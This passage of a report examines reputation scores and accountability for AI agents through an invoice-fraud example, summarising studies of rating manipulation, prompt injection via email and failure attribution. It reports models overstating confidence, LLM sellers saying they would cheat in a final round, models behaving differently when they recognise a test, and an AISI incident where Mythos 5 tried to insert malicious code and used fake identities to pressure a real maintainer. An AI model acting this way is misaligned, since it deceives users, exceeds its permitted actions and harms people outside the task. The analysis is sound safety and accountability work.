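- Bad-mouthing means making false complaints to lower a rival's score.

### Fake reviewers on an open registry

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering and rating AI agents on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single organisation controls. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except its registered owner or operator can rate it. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and rating on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May. They found 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings.

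They then checked whether an agent's average rating met four conditions that a usable score must meet:

1. All the ratings measure the same thing on the same scale.
2. A few hostile ratings cannot move the score wherever the attacker wants.
3. Each rating reflects a real interaction that someone can verify.
4. Manipulating the score costs more than the manipulator can gain.

The average rating met none of these conditions. It failed the first because 764 ratings on Base were above 100, nearly all of them revenue figures.

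The second condition fails because the registry accepts almost any number. If an agent has n ratings that average m, an attacker can move the average to a target τ with one rating of

(n + 1)τ − nm

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would have cut its average to zero. Capping ratings at 100 prevents this, but an attacker can still raise a score with several ratings of 100. The number needed is

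n(τ − m) / (100 − τ)

rounded up. An agent with four ratings that average 80 would need four more to reach 90. The median agent in the study needed only one.

As for the third condition, at least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. The registry does not check the few proofs that reviewers did supply, so they were no help. On Base, 92.6% of ratings with a stated proof of payment came from reviewers whom Xiong and colleagues flagged as coordinated, the same share as among ratings without any evidence.

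The fourth condition fails because a rating costs only the network fee.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median cost of moving an agent's score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left without valid feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

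The last row gives the share of rated agents that had no ratings left once Xiong and colleagues removed those from flagged reviewers.

They flagged reviewers by tracing each account to the one that first funded it and grouping accounts with a common funder. A common funder doesn't prove coordination, since unrelated people who withdraw money from the same exchange could also share one. If the method flagged many honest reviewers, the figures in the last three rows are too high. But some of the behaviour is hard to explain innocently. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts, each of which gave ten ratings of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of those accounts were never active again.

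The scores also appear to contain little information about quality. Among 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, scores on the two chains were uncorrelated.

The study shows that manipulation is cheap and probably common, but not that anyone has lost much money to it. Among agents on Base with payments that Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median agent had received only $0.70, though that is still 259 times the cost of manipulating its score. The market has grown since then. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026), which presents a design for safer payments between agents, reports more than 550,000 agent identities by October 2026.

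### Starting again under a new name

A bad score deters an operator only if the operator cannot escape it by taking a new identity. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms*, studied this problem with a mathematical model in which many players meet at random, occasionally make mistakes and can change identity whenever they like. In this model, cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from players with good reputations. Anyone who changes identity then has to accept that treatment again.

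Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour in which no player can gain by being the only one to change) sustains much more cooperation than the one in which members treat newcomers badly. A community that lets people change names must therefore either treat newcomers badly or invite abuse.

The starting score determines whether an agent benefits from taking a new identity. AGENTCAP starts new agents at 0.80, and an agent with one anomaly needs 79 normal outcomes to recover, which it could avoid by taking a new identity. The beta formula starts new agents at 0.5, so a new identity helps only an agent that has failed more often than it has succeeded.

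The dues also apply to honest newcomers. Suppose a clerk checks a new invoice agent's payments, at €8 per check, until the agent may pay €1,000 without a check. By then the company will have spent €984 on checks. In Friedman and Resnick's model the newcomer bears this cost, but here the company bears it as the vendor's customer, so the dues deter a dishonest vendor less.

### Good conduct until the final round

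An agent can also build up a good record and then exploit it. Suppose an agent makes 123 correct payments, reaches a limit of €1,000 and sends the next €1,000 to a fraudster. The beta formula now counts 123 successes and one failure, which gives a limit of €504, so the agent can steal about half as much again with its next payment.

*MiniRep* mentions an older system, TrustGuard, that counters this strategy by also considering how a score is changing. But a rule that reacts only to sudden drops, like TRAP's, can miss an agent whose conduct gets worse slowly.

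Cheating is most tempting when a good reputation is about to lose its value. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, simulated an online market to see how AI agents respond. In each of five runs, ten sellers and ten buyers traded for ten rounds, all running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. A seller earned $4 on an honestly advertised high-quality product and $6 on a low-quality one advertised as high-quality. Buyers learned the true quality only after paying, and then rated the seller.

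Lei and colleagues measured intent by interviewing every seller in every round. In one question, they asked the seller to imagine that this was the final round and that its reputation would then disappear, and to say whether it would switch to low quality to maximise profit or stay honest. Every seller answered every time that it would switch to low quality.

This result is weaker evidence of planning than it seems, because the question described the opportunity and named the profitable answer, and the sellers' instructions gave profit as their sole objective. A seller that had never thought about the final round would probably have given the same answer. The question about whitewashing was also leading, because it said that past fraud had earned the sellers many bad reviews. In response, 63% of the answers favoured a new identity. Another question asked whether sellers would cut prices to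 build a reputation, although the market fixed all prices.

The sellers behaved more honestly than their answers suggested. Low-quality products passed off as high-quality made up 26% of listings by one count in the paper and 13% of sales by another. Cheating was the most profitable choice in all ten rounds because every product sold whatever the seller's rating, but nobody had told the sellers to cheat. They also took a new identity about 11 times per run, or roughly once per seller.

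### Agents that overstate their confidence

Some trust scores, such as Shi and colleagues' safety margin ratio, include the agent's own estimate of its chances of success. Roy and colleagues' access system gives more weight to assessors that state more confidence. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies what happens when an agent gains from giving a high estimate.

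In the game, a user decides whether to do a task herself or delegate it. A completed task is worth 1 to her, doing it herself costs 0.5, and delegating it costs a fee of 0.1. She should therefore delegate if the agent's chance of success is above 60%. The agent knows whether its chance is 85% or 15%, and reports one of these two figures. It collects the fee even if it fails, but a failure may damage its reputation in the next round.

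Arghal and colleagues proved that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in the two-round game. If the user believes that agents report honestly, she will blame a failure after a high report on bad luck, so an agent can overstate its chance of success without harming its reputation.

An AI model, gpt-oss-120b, then took the agent's place and was told its true chance of success, so honest misjudgement could not explain false reports. Across 4,000 trials covering 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the weight on the current round, the model reported 85% on 56% of the tasks where its chance was 15%. It almost never understated its chances.

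The prompt told the model that it was a "strategic" agent, that such an agent's report need not be true, and that it should maximise its payoff. The 56% therefore measures how often the model overclaims when it has permission and a reason to, not how often agents do so in ordinary work. The prompt's wording also affected the rate.

Arghal and colleagues repeated the test with real mathematics questions, for which the model had to estimate its own chance of being right. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.10 outside the game and by 0.19 inside it. Inside the game, its confidence was also less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. When it reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 86.8% of the time outside the game and 74.0% inside it.

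They calculated from the results of the first experiment that a user who took the reports at face value would lose 68% of the benefit of delegating. Even if she knew exactly how often the agent exaggerated, 71% of that loss would remain, because she could discount high reports but could not tell which of them were true.

Charging the operator for failures could change the incentive. If the operator received the 0.10 fee only for a success and paid the user 0.15 for a failure, it would lose about 0.11 on average from a false high report and earn about 0.06 on average from a true one. Arghal and colleagues did not test such a penalty, and it would affect the model's reports only if the operator trained or instructed the model with the penalty in mind.

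### Borrowed standing and false complaints

Suppose the company adds an agent that reads incoming mail and has no permission to pay anyone. A fraudulent email leads this agent to tell the invoice agent that the finance manager has approved a payment. The invoice agent requests the payment, and the policy engine approves it because the invoice agent has a good score. That score may be accurate, but it is based on payments that began with ordinary invoices, not with a message from another agent that had been deceived.

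Mistakes can spread in the same way. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, describe an agent that picks the wrong customer number and passes it to a second agent, which treats it as already checked. They compiled their list of possible threats with the help of an AI model and had an expert review it, so the list doesn't show how often such failures happen.

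An operator can also buy a trusted identity. An ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can transfer, and the ratings stay attached to the token. A buyer can therefore run a completely different agent under the previous agent's ratings.

False complaints are easy to make where anyone can rate anyone, but a low score does not prove that a rival caused it. On BNB Smart Chain, ratings from flagged reviewers lowered the median affected score by about 9 points among agents that also had other ratings. One group of 20 reviewers there wrote 21,863 ratings, 73% of which were exactly 70. That looks more like automated mass rating than an attack on particular competitors.

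Under AGENTCAP, a few fraudulent invoices can be enough for an attacker to stop the invoice agent without ever rating it. A score that falls sharply after a failure protects well against defection, but it also makes sabotage easy.

### What the defences cost

Each defence also imposes a cost on honest users:

| Manipulation | Defence | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reviewers | Count only ratings tied to a verified payment, and limit the influence of each funder | The platform has to match payments to ratings, and customers lose privacy |
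| New identity | Low starting trust, or a charge for each identity | Honest newcomers pay too |
| Good conduct, then defection | A cap on losses, or a deposit that a cheat forfeits | Large honest payments take longer, and deposits tie up money |
| Overstated confidence | Records of outcomes that the agent cannot write | The evidence arrives late |
| Borrowed standing | Apply the lowest authority in the delegation chain | Trusted agents can do less for other agents |
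| False complaints | Have a person check a complaint before it has a lasting effect | Checking takes staff time, and true complaints take longer to count |

**Verified payments.** Requiring ratings to be tied to verified payments may add only transaction fees to the cost of an attack, because an attacker can pay its own agent, get the money back and leave a rating tied to a real transaction. Matching payments to agents can also be difficult. Reviewers on Base supplied 669 payment references, but 668 led to the same shared holding account, so they did not show which agent had done the work.

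A more robust formula helps only when there are enough ratings. Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the average with a median or a trimmed average. An attacker needs about half of the ratings to control a median. Rated agents on Base had only 4.3 ratings on average, so five fake ratings would usually be a majority.

**Costly identities.** *AGNT2* (2026), a design for markets where agents trade with one another, requires a deposit for each identity and gives more weight to agents with many different trading partners. The platform has to be able to confiscate the deposit, because an attacker who gets it back loses only the interest. The weighting would hurt an honest agent that works for a single large customer. Banning anonymous accounts would be stricter, but *Cheap Pseudonyms*, a set of lecture slides on Friedman and Resnick's work, warns that some communities could not function without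 them.

**Capped losses.** Zhang and colleagues accept that attackers will create fake identities, and limit how much they can steal. In AgentValve, each link from one agent to another has a capacity, which is a dollar limit on the payments it can support. Apart from some starting links, an agent creates capacity by paying another agent and then giving positive feedback. A payment can go through only if a chain of links from payer to recipient has enough unused capacity. If honest agents have extended only two links to an attacker's group, each with a capacity of $10, the group can take at most $20, however many identities it contains and however highly they rate one another. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, losses stayed within the cap.

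Negative feedback in AgentValve permanently uses up capacity, so an attacker could block honest trade with false complaints. The attacker must first pay honest agents, however, and if chains can have at most four links, each dollar it pays lets it destroy at most three dollars of capacity between honest agents. Approving a typical payment costs between $0.04 and $0.21. An honest provider that nobody trusts yet also has to pay for its first link.

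**Forfeited deposits.** Lei and colleagues also ran their market with optional guarantees. A seller could deposit $8 to back a claim of high quality, and would lose it if a buyer paid $1 to challenge the claim and the claim was false. If p is the chance of a challenge, a cheating seller earns an average of 6 − 8p dollars, which is less than the $4 an honest seller earns once p is above one quarter. With guarantees, fake sales fell from about 46 to 14 per run, and both buyers and sellers did better.

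The guarantees reduced fake sales much less in runs where sellers had read a message about a price war, from 9.8 per run to 8.0. The simulation also made every challenge correct. A company would have to pay someone to settle disputes about whether an agent had done a job properly, and that person could make mistakes.

### Inside one organisation

A company that runs its own agents controls who gets an identity and which systems write the logs. Strangers cannot rate the invoice agent, so fake reviewers are no longer a problem. The agent also cannot take a new name if it has no permission to create accounts. The company can compare each payment with its bank statement instead of relying on ratings.

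The people who run the agent can still improve its record without improving the agent. If they split a €2,000 invoice into ten payments of €200, they get ten successes instead of one. They can also choose which invoices the agent receives. Suppose both of its wrong payments were among the 40 most unusual invoices, and the department had sent those 40 to a clerk instead. The agent would then have 360 successes and no failures, and the beta formula would give it a limit of €2,896 instead of about €1,070.

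The higher limit is partly justified while the clerk keeps handling the unusual invoices, but unjustified if the agent takes them over. The log should therefore also list the invoices the agent did not handle, and someone outside the department should calculate the score.

Control over identities and logs does not prevent defection. A model may behave well when it recognises a test and differently in live use, and a vendor may replace the model without telling the company. The agent can still overstate its confidence. Borrowed standing may become more common, because agents in the same company constantly pass work to one another. The invoice agent should check the bank account and the approval in the company's own records, whatever another agent has told it.

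Text from outside still reaches the agents, and some evidence only looks independent. If the company counts a payment as correct once the supplier confirms it, a fraudster posing as the supplier can confirm a fraudulent payment. The confirmation has to come from a contact that was in the company's records before the invoice arrived.

When the invoice agent starts dealing with suppliers' agents, the company again faces the problems of an open market, because it doesn't control those agents' identities or records. A bad score from a public registry may justify asking a clerk to check the supplier, but a good score should not raise any payment limit, since it may have cost less than a cent to obtain.

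## Who answers when an agent fails

Payment limits and defences against manipulation reduce losses, but some wrong payments will still go through. Suppose the invoice agent has now made 1,400 payments, 7 of them wrong, and has a beta score of 0.994. An email that seems to come from a regular supplier contains an €800 invoice, new bank details and a hidden instruction to treat those details as confirmed. A second agent, which reads the company's mail, tells the invoice agent that someone has checked the details, and the invoice agent requests the payment. Because the account is new, the policy engine sends the request to the finance manager. Her screen shows that the invoice agent's score is above the required 0.99. She approves the payment, and the €800 goes to a fraudster.

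The case also involves the company that deployed the agents, the vendor that sold it the invoice agent and the developer of the AI model inside that agent. Asking which of them is "responsible" combines four questions: what caused the failure, whose job it was to prevent it, who must explain it, and who pays.

### Four questions about one payment

| | Part in causing the failure | Job in preventing it | What it can explain | Whether it might pay |
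|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Its model obeyed the hidden instruction | Test for prompt injection and report known weaknesses | How the model behaved in tests | If a contract or the law makes it liable |
| Agent vendor | Its agent accepted the bank details unchecked | Deliver what the contract promised | How the agent treats messages from other agents | If it broke the contract |
| Deploying company | It allowed payments to accounts missing from its records | Set permissions, fixed rules and limits | Why it gave the agent this authority | It bears the loss first |
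| Finance manager | She approved the payment | Judge the request, if she had the means to | What she saw and why she approved | Rarely, because the employer usually bears such losses |
| Mail agent | It reported a check that nobody had made | None, because software has no duties | Nothing beyond its log | No |

The mail agent's message helped cause the loss, but the agent can't owe anyone an explanation or repayment, so we have to ask whether the company that runs it does. An insurer might pay for the whole loss without having caused it or been responsible for preventing it. The company may have to explain the payment to its auditors even if the vendor was at fault. It will probably also have to pay twice, because paying a fraudster doesn't usually settle the debt to the real supplier.

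Who should have prevented the failure depends on how the company assigned the work. If nobody was assigned to compare new bank details with the supplier records, the company as a whole is responsible, and blaming the nearest employee would be a mistake.

### Automated failure attribution

Failure attribution means finding which agent, step or component caused a failure. Engineers usually do this by reading logs, which takes a long time when several agents pass work to one another. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI model could do it for them. For their benchmark, Who&When, they collected failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. An algorithm assembled 126 of these systems, each for a particular question, and people designed the other one by hand. For each of 184 failures, three human experts named the agent responsible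 and the decisive step. The experts spent 84 hours on this and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers, which they settled by discussion.

GPT-4o searched each log for the mistake in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. Reading the whole log was best for naming the agent responsible, with an accuracy of 53.5%. Reading one step at a time was best for finding the step, but its accuracy was only 14.2%, compared with about 12% for random guessing. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the right steps.

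Results improved a lot in 2026. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the figures in the last row of this table, obtained with Claude Opus 5. No method in the table had access to the correct answer to the original task.

| | Agent, algorithm-built systems | Step, algorithm-built systems | Agent, hand-built system | Step, hand-built system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
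| Random guessing | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Best of the three 2025 methods | 51.1% | 16.6% | 53.4% | 8.8% |
| Adaptive Influence Graphs, 2026 | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |

Another method, CHIEF, did better at naming the responsible agent in the hand-built system, with 72.4% accuracy. Much of the progress seems to come from better models, because the simple step-by-step method also improved greatly with Claude Opus 5, finding the right step in 42.4% of failures in algorithm-built systems and 25.9% in the hand-built one.

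In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) start from the final result and work backwards through the handoffs between agents. In the invoice case, this would lead from the payment to the invoice agent's request and then to the mail agent's message. Their method found the exact step more often than every method they tested it against. In the four main comparisons, it beat the next best by 1.8 to 3.3 percentage points while processing 66% to 90% less text.

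A method can identify the agent responsible for a failure without identifying what went wrong. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o identified the right agent in 59.8% of the hand-built system's failures but the right step in only 6.9%. In a dispute between the vendor and the company over the €800, a verdict against the invoice agent would be of little use if it cited the wrong action.

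High accuracy in identifying where an agent failed can also mean very little. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) replayed 596 failures by agents handling airline bookings and retail orders to find the first action after which the customer's goal was out of reach. Only 66 failures had such an action. In most of the others, the agent gave up while success was still possible, and the step where it gave up was labeled decisive by convention. As a result, a rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, but it did little better than chance on the failures with a confirmed decisive step.

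Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend reporting how much a method improves on rules of this kind. Several published methods still clearly outperform such rules on other data. A preference for late steps would be uninformative and would also harm accountability. The last decision before the €800 left the account was the finance manager's approval, so a tool that favoured late steps would tend to attribute the failure to her.

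A wrong payment is easier to trace than an agent that gives up, because it is a definite action. Failures that involve only one agent are easier still. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves these failures out of its tests because methods already get nearly all of them right on a newer version of the benchmark. When several agents are involved, the company should use automated attribution to decide which log entries to read first, and can also use it to look for patterns across many failures. All three of the 2025 methods were often wrong about individual cases, but they correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often in the hand-built system.

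In *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose giving software more power. In their design, agents sign their records, and a program on a shared ledger records the result of a dispute, confiscates deposits and revokes permissions. They acknowledge that a signature shows who submitted a record but not whether it is true. The mail agent, for example, could have correctly signed its false message. Suspending an agent on weak evidence is a sensible precaution, but confiscating a deposit penalises the agent's operator, who should be able to contest the finding with a human reviewer.

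### When several causes are each necessary

Who&When defines a decisive error using a counterfactual test. A mistaken action is decisive if replacing it with a correct one, while leaving everything before it unchanged, would have made the task succeed.

The €800 payment has several decisive errors by this test. The loss would not have happened if the mail agent had marked the new bank details as unverified, if the invoice agent had compared them with the supplier records, if the company had made that comparison a fixed rule, or if the finance manager had phoned the supplier. The loss therefore required all four failures.

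Zhang and colleagues resolve such cases by choosing the earliest decisive error, which here is the mail agent's message. That makes the benchmark easier to score, but there is no particular reason to treat the earliest error as the cause. If the company repaired only the mail agent, another fraudster could put the same instruction in the invoice itself. *DeFA* (2026) notes that the newer version of the benchmark accepts more than one answer for some failures.

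The definition also lets investigators correct later actions. If this includes fixing unrelated mistakes, they may blame the first mistake for a failure that fixing it alone would not have prevented.

The opposite problem arises when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. Suppose the email and the attached invoice each contained a hidden instruction that the invoice agent would have obeyed. The loss would still have happened if only one had been removed, so investigators who change one thing at a time will find that neither was necessary, although together they explain the loss. They have to remove both to see their effect.

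Even a perfect test of causes would not show who should have acted differently, because that depends on what each party's job was. This fraud could not have happened without both the finance manager's approval and the supplier's decision to use email, but nobody would say the supplier did anything wrong.

### The UK test incident of July 2026

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, shows what such an investigation can establish. During a cybersecurity exercise on simulated networks, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's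 maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI controlled the conditions of the test. It deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, as was standard in its tests. It also wrote the task and chose general security monitoring that was not designed to watch the agents as they worked. In a number of runs, an error in the instructions made the task seem impossible to complete within the rules. That error can't fully explain why the agent overstepped, because it also did so in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

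Anthropic controlled the model's training and gave AISI access to a version without the filters that protect its public models. The maintainer controlled the last barrier, but had never agreed to take part in a test and had no duty to AISI or Anthropic.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three other incidents in which its models got into real computer systems. The models reached the internet because another organisation's test environment was misconfigured. Their conduct was similar, but the question about prevention has a different answer, because the access in these incidents was a mistake, whereas AISI had decided to leave the connection open.

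Anthropic and AISI both published investigations in October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs (cited in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities*, 2026). AISI's investigation is *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). Both organisations replayed the most serious run without a real internet connection and changed the model's input, which is the counterfactual test in practice. An AI model can act differently each time, so they repeated each replay and compared rates.

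| Investigator and starting point | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early in the run | None | Began the attack in 83% of replays |
| Anthropic, early in the run | Model's earlier reasoning notes possible harm to real people | Began the attack in 13% |
| Anthropic, middle or late in the attack | None | Stopped in 2% |
| Anthropic, middle or late in the attack | Transcript shows that the developers are real | Stopped in 5% |
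| AISI, just before the malicious code was submitted | 16 clarifications that the target and the internet were real | Continued in all 25 replays |
| AISI, same point | The same, plus a section telling it not to attack | Continued in 3 of 25 |

The model probably would not have carried out the attack if it had considered the harm early on, but information about the harm made little difference once the attack was under way. Anthropic suggests that the model builds up "momentum". The two sets of replays are not directly comparable, because Anthropic changed the model's own reasoning in its early replays, while AISI changed a summary of the model's earlier work. Still, an investigator who ran only the late replays might have concluded that the model's failure to consider harm had almost nothing to do with the attack.

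The records showed what the agents did, in which runs and under which settings, but not what Mythos 5 believed was real. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked it directly, after about four clarifications it said more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet it continued the attack in replays with the same information. In a human employee, this would be strong evidence of intent, but a model's answer to a separate question may not reflect what influenced its actions during the task.

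The model's own explanations are also poor evidence. It often claimed that the maintainer was simulated and gave reasons that didn't support this, for example that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many real developers have. Järviniemi and colleagues found no clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real. They suspect that training had rewarded reasoning that helps complete tasks, whether or not it is sound, but they lack the information about Anthropic's training needed to test this. Anthropic is best placed to test it, but would be judging its own work. Newer Anthropic models attacked less often, but they also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, so it isn't clear how much the models themselves had improved.

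AISI and Anthropic have both publicly explained what happened, and AISI is giving the evaluation organisation METR access to the transcripts for an independent review. No harm came to light, so the question of who pays did not arise in the same way, but The Record reports that incidents of this kind have raised questions about liability.

AISI did not need a complete account of the causes before changing the things it controlled. AISI (2026) argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. It paused its riskiest tests and, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes, tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests.

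### Does a score above the threshold excuse the approver?

The finance manager could defend her approval of the €800 payment like this:

1. The company had agreed that a score of 0.99 was high enough for a payment of this size.
2. The agent's score was 0.994.
3. A person who follows an agreed standard acts reasonably.
4. She therefore acted reasonably and does not deserve blame.

This argument is serious because a score of 0.994 means that about 6 in every 1,000 payments will be wrong even if everybody does their job. If the company blames her for each of them, she will start to check every invoice, and the saving of €8 per payment will disappear. It would also be unfair to apply a stricter standard after a loss than the one agreed beforehand. Because the company knew that some payments would be wrong, a wrong payment is weak evidence of a bad decision.

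The first premise fails if the threshold was badly chosen. Suppose the fraudulent invoice had been for €4,800 and the required score had still been 0.99. At a score of 0.994, the expected loss would have been about €27, more than three times the saving, and the expected-loss rule would have required a score above 0.998. If the finance director set the threshold and the manager had no power to change it, her defence may still succeed, but the director has to explain the choice. The manager can't use the threshold as an excuse if she set it herself.

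A threshold can also become outdated. AISI says it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. Its settings were common practice among testers, which explains the decision but does not show that it was still a good one. Courts have long distinguished common practice from adequate care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though tugs did not generally carry them.

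The second premise fails if the score was invalid. Suppose the vendor had replaced the model a week earlier, so that the old model had made nearly all of the 1,400 payments. The 0.994 on the screen would then have been the old model's score. If the vendor told no one about the change, the manager has a good excuse and the vendor has to explain why it gave no notice. If the vendor told the company, the person whose job was to reset the score is answerable. If the manager herself received the notice, she knew that the score described a different agent.

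The third premise fails if she ignored a warning. The agent's score is the same for every invoice, whether genuine or fraudulent. Suppose her screen had shown that the email came from an address the supplier had never used. Even if just one in fifty such requests is fraudulent, the expected loss on €800 is €16, twice the cost of having someone check. A reasonable person would have called the supplier, regardless of the agent's average score.

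A valid score above a sensible threshold can therefore excuse the approver if nothing about the request suggested a problem, but it doesn't excuse the company. The company chose the standard, so if the manager followed it correctly, the company has to explain any fault in it. If there was no fault, the €800 is one of the losses the company accepted when it set the threshold, and the company should bear it.

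### Blame without control

The excuse argument raises the worry that nobody will answer for a failure. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish raises the opposite worry, that a human operator can take the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the organisation behind it, at the operator's expense.

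One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States, after which much of the early blame fell on the operators. A valve had stuck open, letting cooling water escape. When a light on the control panel went out, the operators thought the valve had closed, but the light showed only whether the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators were wrong, but the panel's designers had made that mistake easy to make.

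The finance manager's screen could mislead her in much the same way. If a green mark means only that the agent's past average is above 0.99, she may think it means someone has checked this invoice. She also has 150 requests to get through in an hour, which leaves 24 seconds for each. That isn't enough time to call a supplier, but she will still appear in the log as the approver.

To judge whether she had real control, the company can check whether she had the information that would have revealed the fraud and the time to look at it. It can also check whether she could refuse a payment without asking anyone, and what happened to people who refused many payments. If her manager had complained about delays every time she stopped a payment, she had little practical power to refuse, even if the rules allowed it.

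The UK incident could easily have produced a moral crumple zone. AISI says the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance. If the maintainer had given in to the pressure, the project's records would have shown a person approving malicious code, but not that an AI agent was behind the fake identities or that the maintainer was the last safeguard in somebody else's experiment.

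People can also use the idea of a moral crumple zone to excuse too much. A manager who had ten requests a day to review, a clear warning and the power to refuse was in control, however sophisticated the software was. It would be wrong to treat her as a victim of the system just because an AI agent made the request.

A company can reduce the problem in advance by asking people to approve only what they can judge. The finance manager can judge whether the company ordered the goods, but not whether a model resists prompt injection. Her signature on the second point would protect others from blame without preventing a failure.

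### What the law decides

Courts mostly decide who pays. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered a chatbot's mistake. Jake Moffatt needed to fly after his grandmother's death, and the chatbot on the airline's website told him he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

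Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers. Having the correct policy on another page did not excuse the airline, because customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

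The decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information and did not act on anyone's behalf. But the decision clearly answers one question in the table above, which is whether a company that deploys an agent can avoid liability to a customer by blaming the agent. It can't. The decision does not settle how the company would share the cost with a vendor or a model developer, neither of which was a party to the case.

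In the European Union, a new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules. The new directive expressly covers software, including AI systems. It makes the manufacturer liable for damage that a defect causes, even if the manufacturer was not at fault. The manufacturer also remains liable for a defect that appears after the sale if it came from an update under the manufacturer's control, which would include a replacement AI model.

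The directive would not help the company recover its €800. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data they do not use for work. It does not cover purely financial losses. It would apply if, for example, an agent controlling a home's heating let the pipes freeze and burst. The company's claim against its vendor depends mainly on their contract and on national law.

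For claims it does cover, the directive makes evidence easier to get. A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. The defendant can also ask for relevant evidence from the claimant.

The claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court has to presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

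- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule that was meant to prevent this kind of damage
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. When proof is excessively difficult, especially because the technology is complex, the claimant only has to show that the defect, the causal link or both are likely. The defendant can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

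These rules avoid some of the difficulties of failure attribution. A homeowner with burst pipes doesn't have to find the decisive step in a log of 150 steps, which the best published methods often fail to do, or choose between several necessary causes. If two companies are liable for the same damage, the homeowner can claim the full amount from either, and the companies can then divide the cost between themselves. The excuse argument is weak here, because liability without fault doesn't depend on whether anyone acted reasonably.

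No court or regulator appears to have relied on an AI agent's trust score. The closest cases concern scores for people. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed a judge to consider a software-generated estimate of a defendant's risk of reoffending, but ruled that the score could not determine the sentence and that judges must receive written warnings about its limits.

A trust score would probably be used in a case as evidence of reasonable care. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. Accuracy tests and a sensible threshold might have helped it argue that it had been careful, though the chatbot's answer would still have been false. The same records could also help the claimant. If a heating agent's score had fallen for a month before the pipes burst and the manufacturer had done nothing, the claimant could cite the score as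 evidence of carelessness.

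## Records that let an auditor check the decision

A trust score can help or damage the company's case in a dispute only if someone can still check it, perhaps a year after the payment. By then the score has changed, the vendor may have replaced the model, and the finance manager may have left. The company therefore needs an audit record that lets a stranger recompute the original score, see which rule applied and identify who authorized the action, using only the record and its attached documents.

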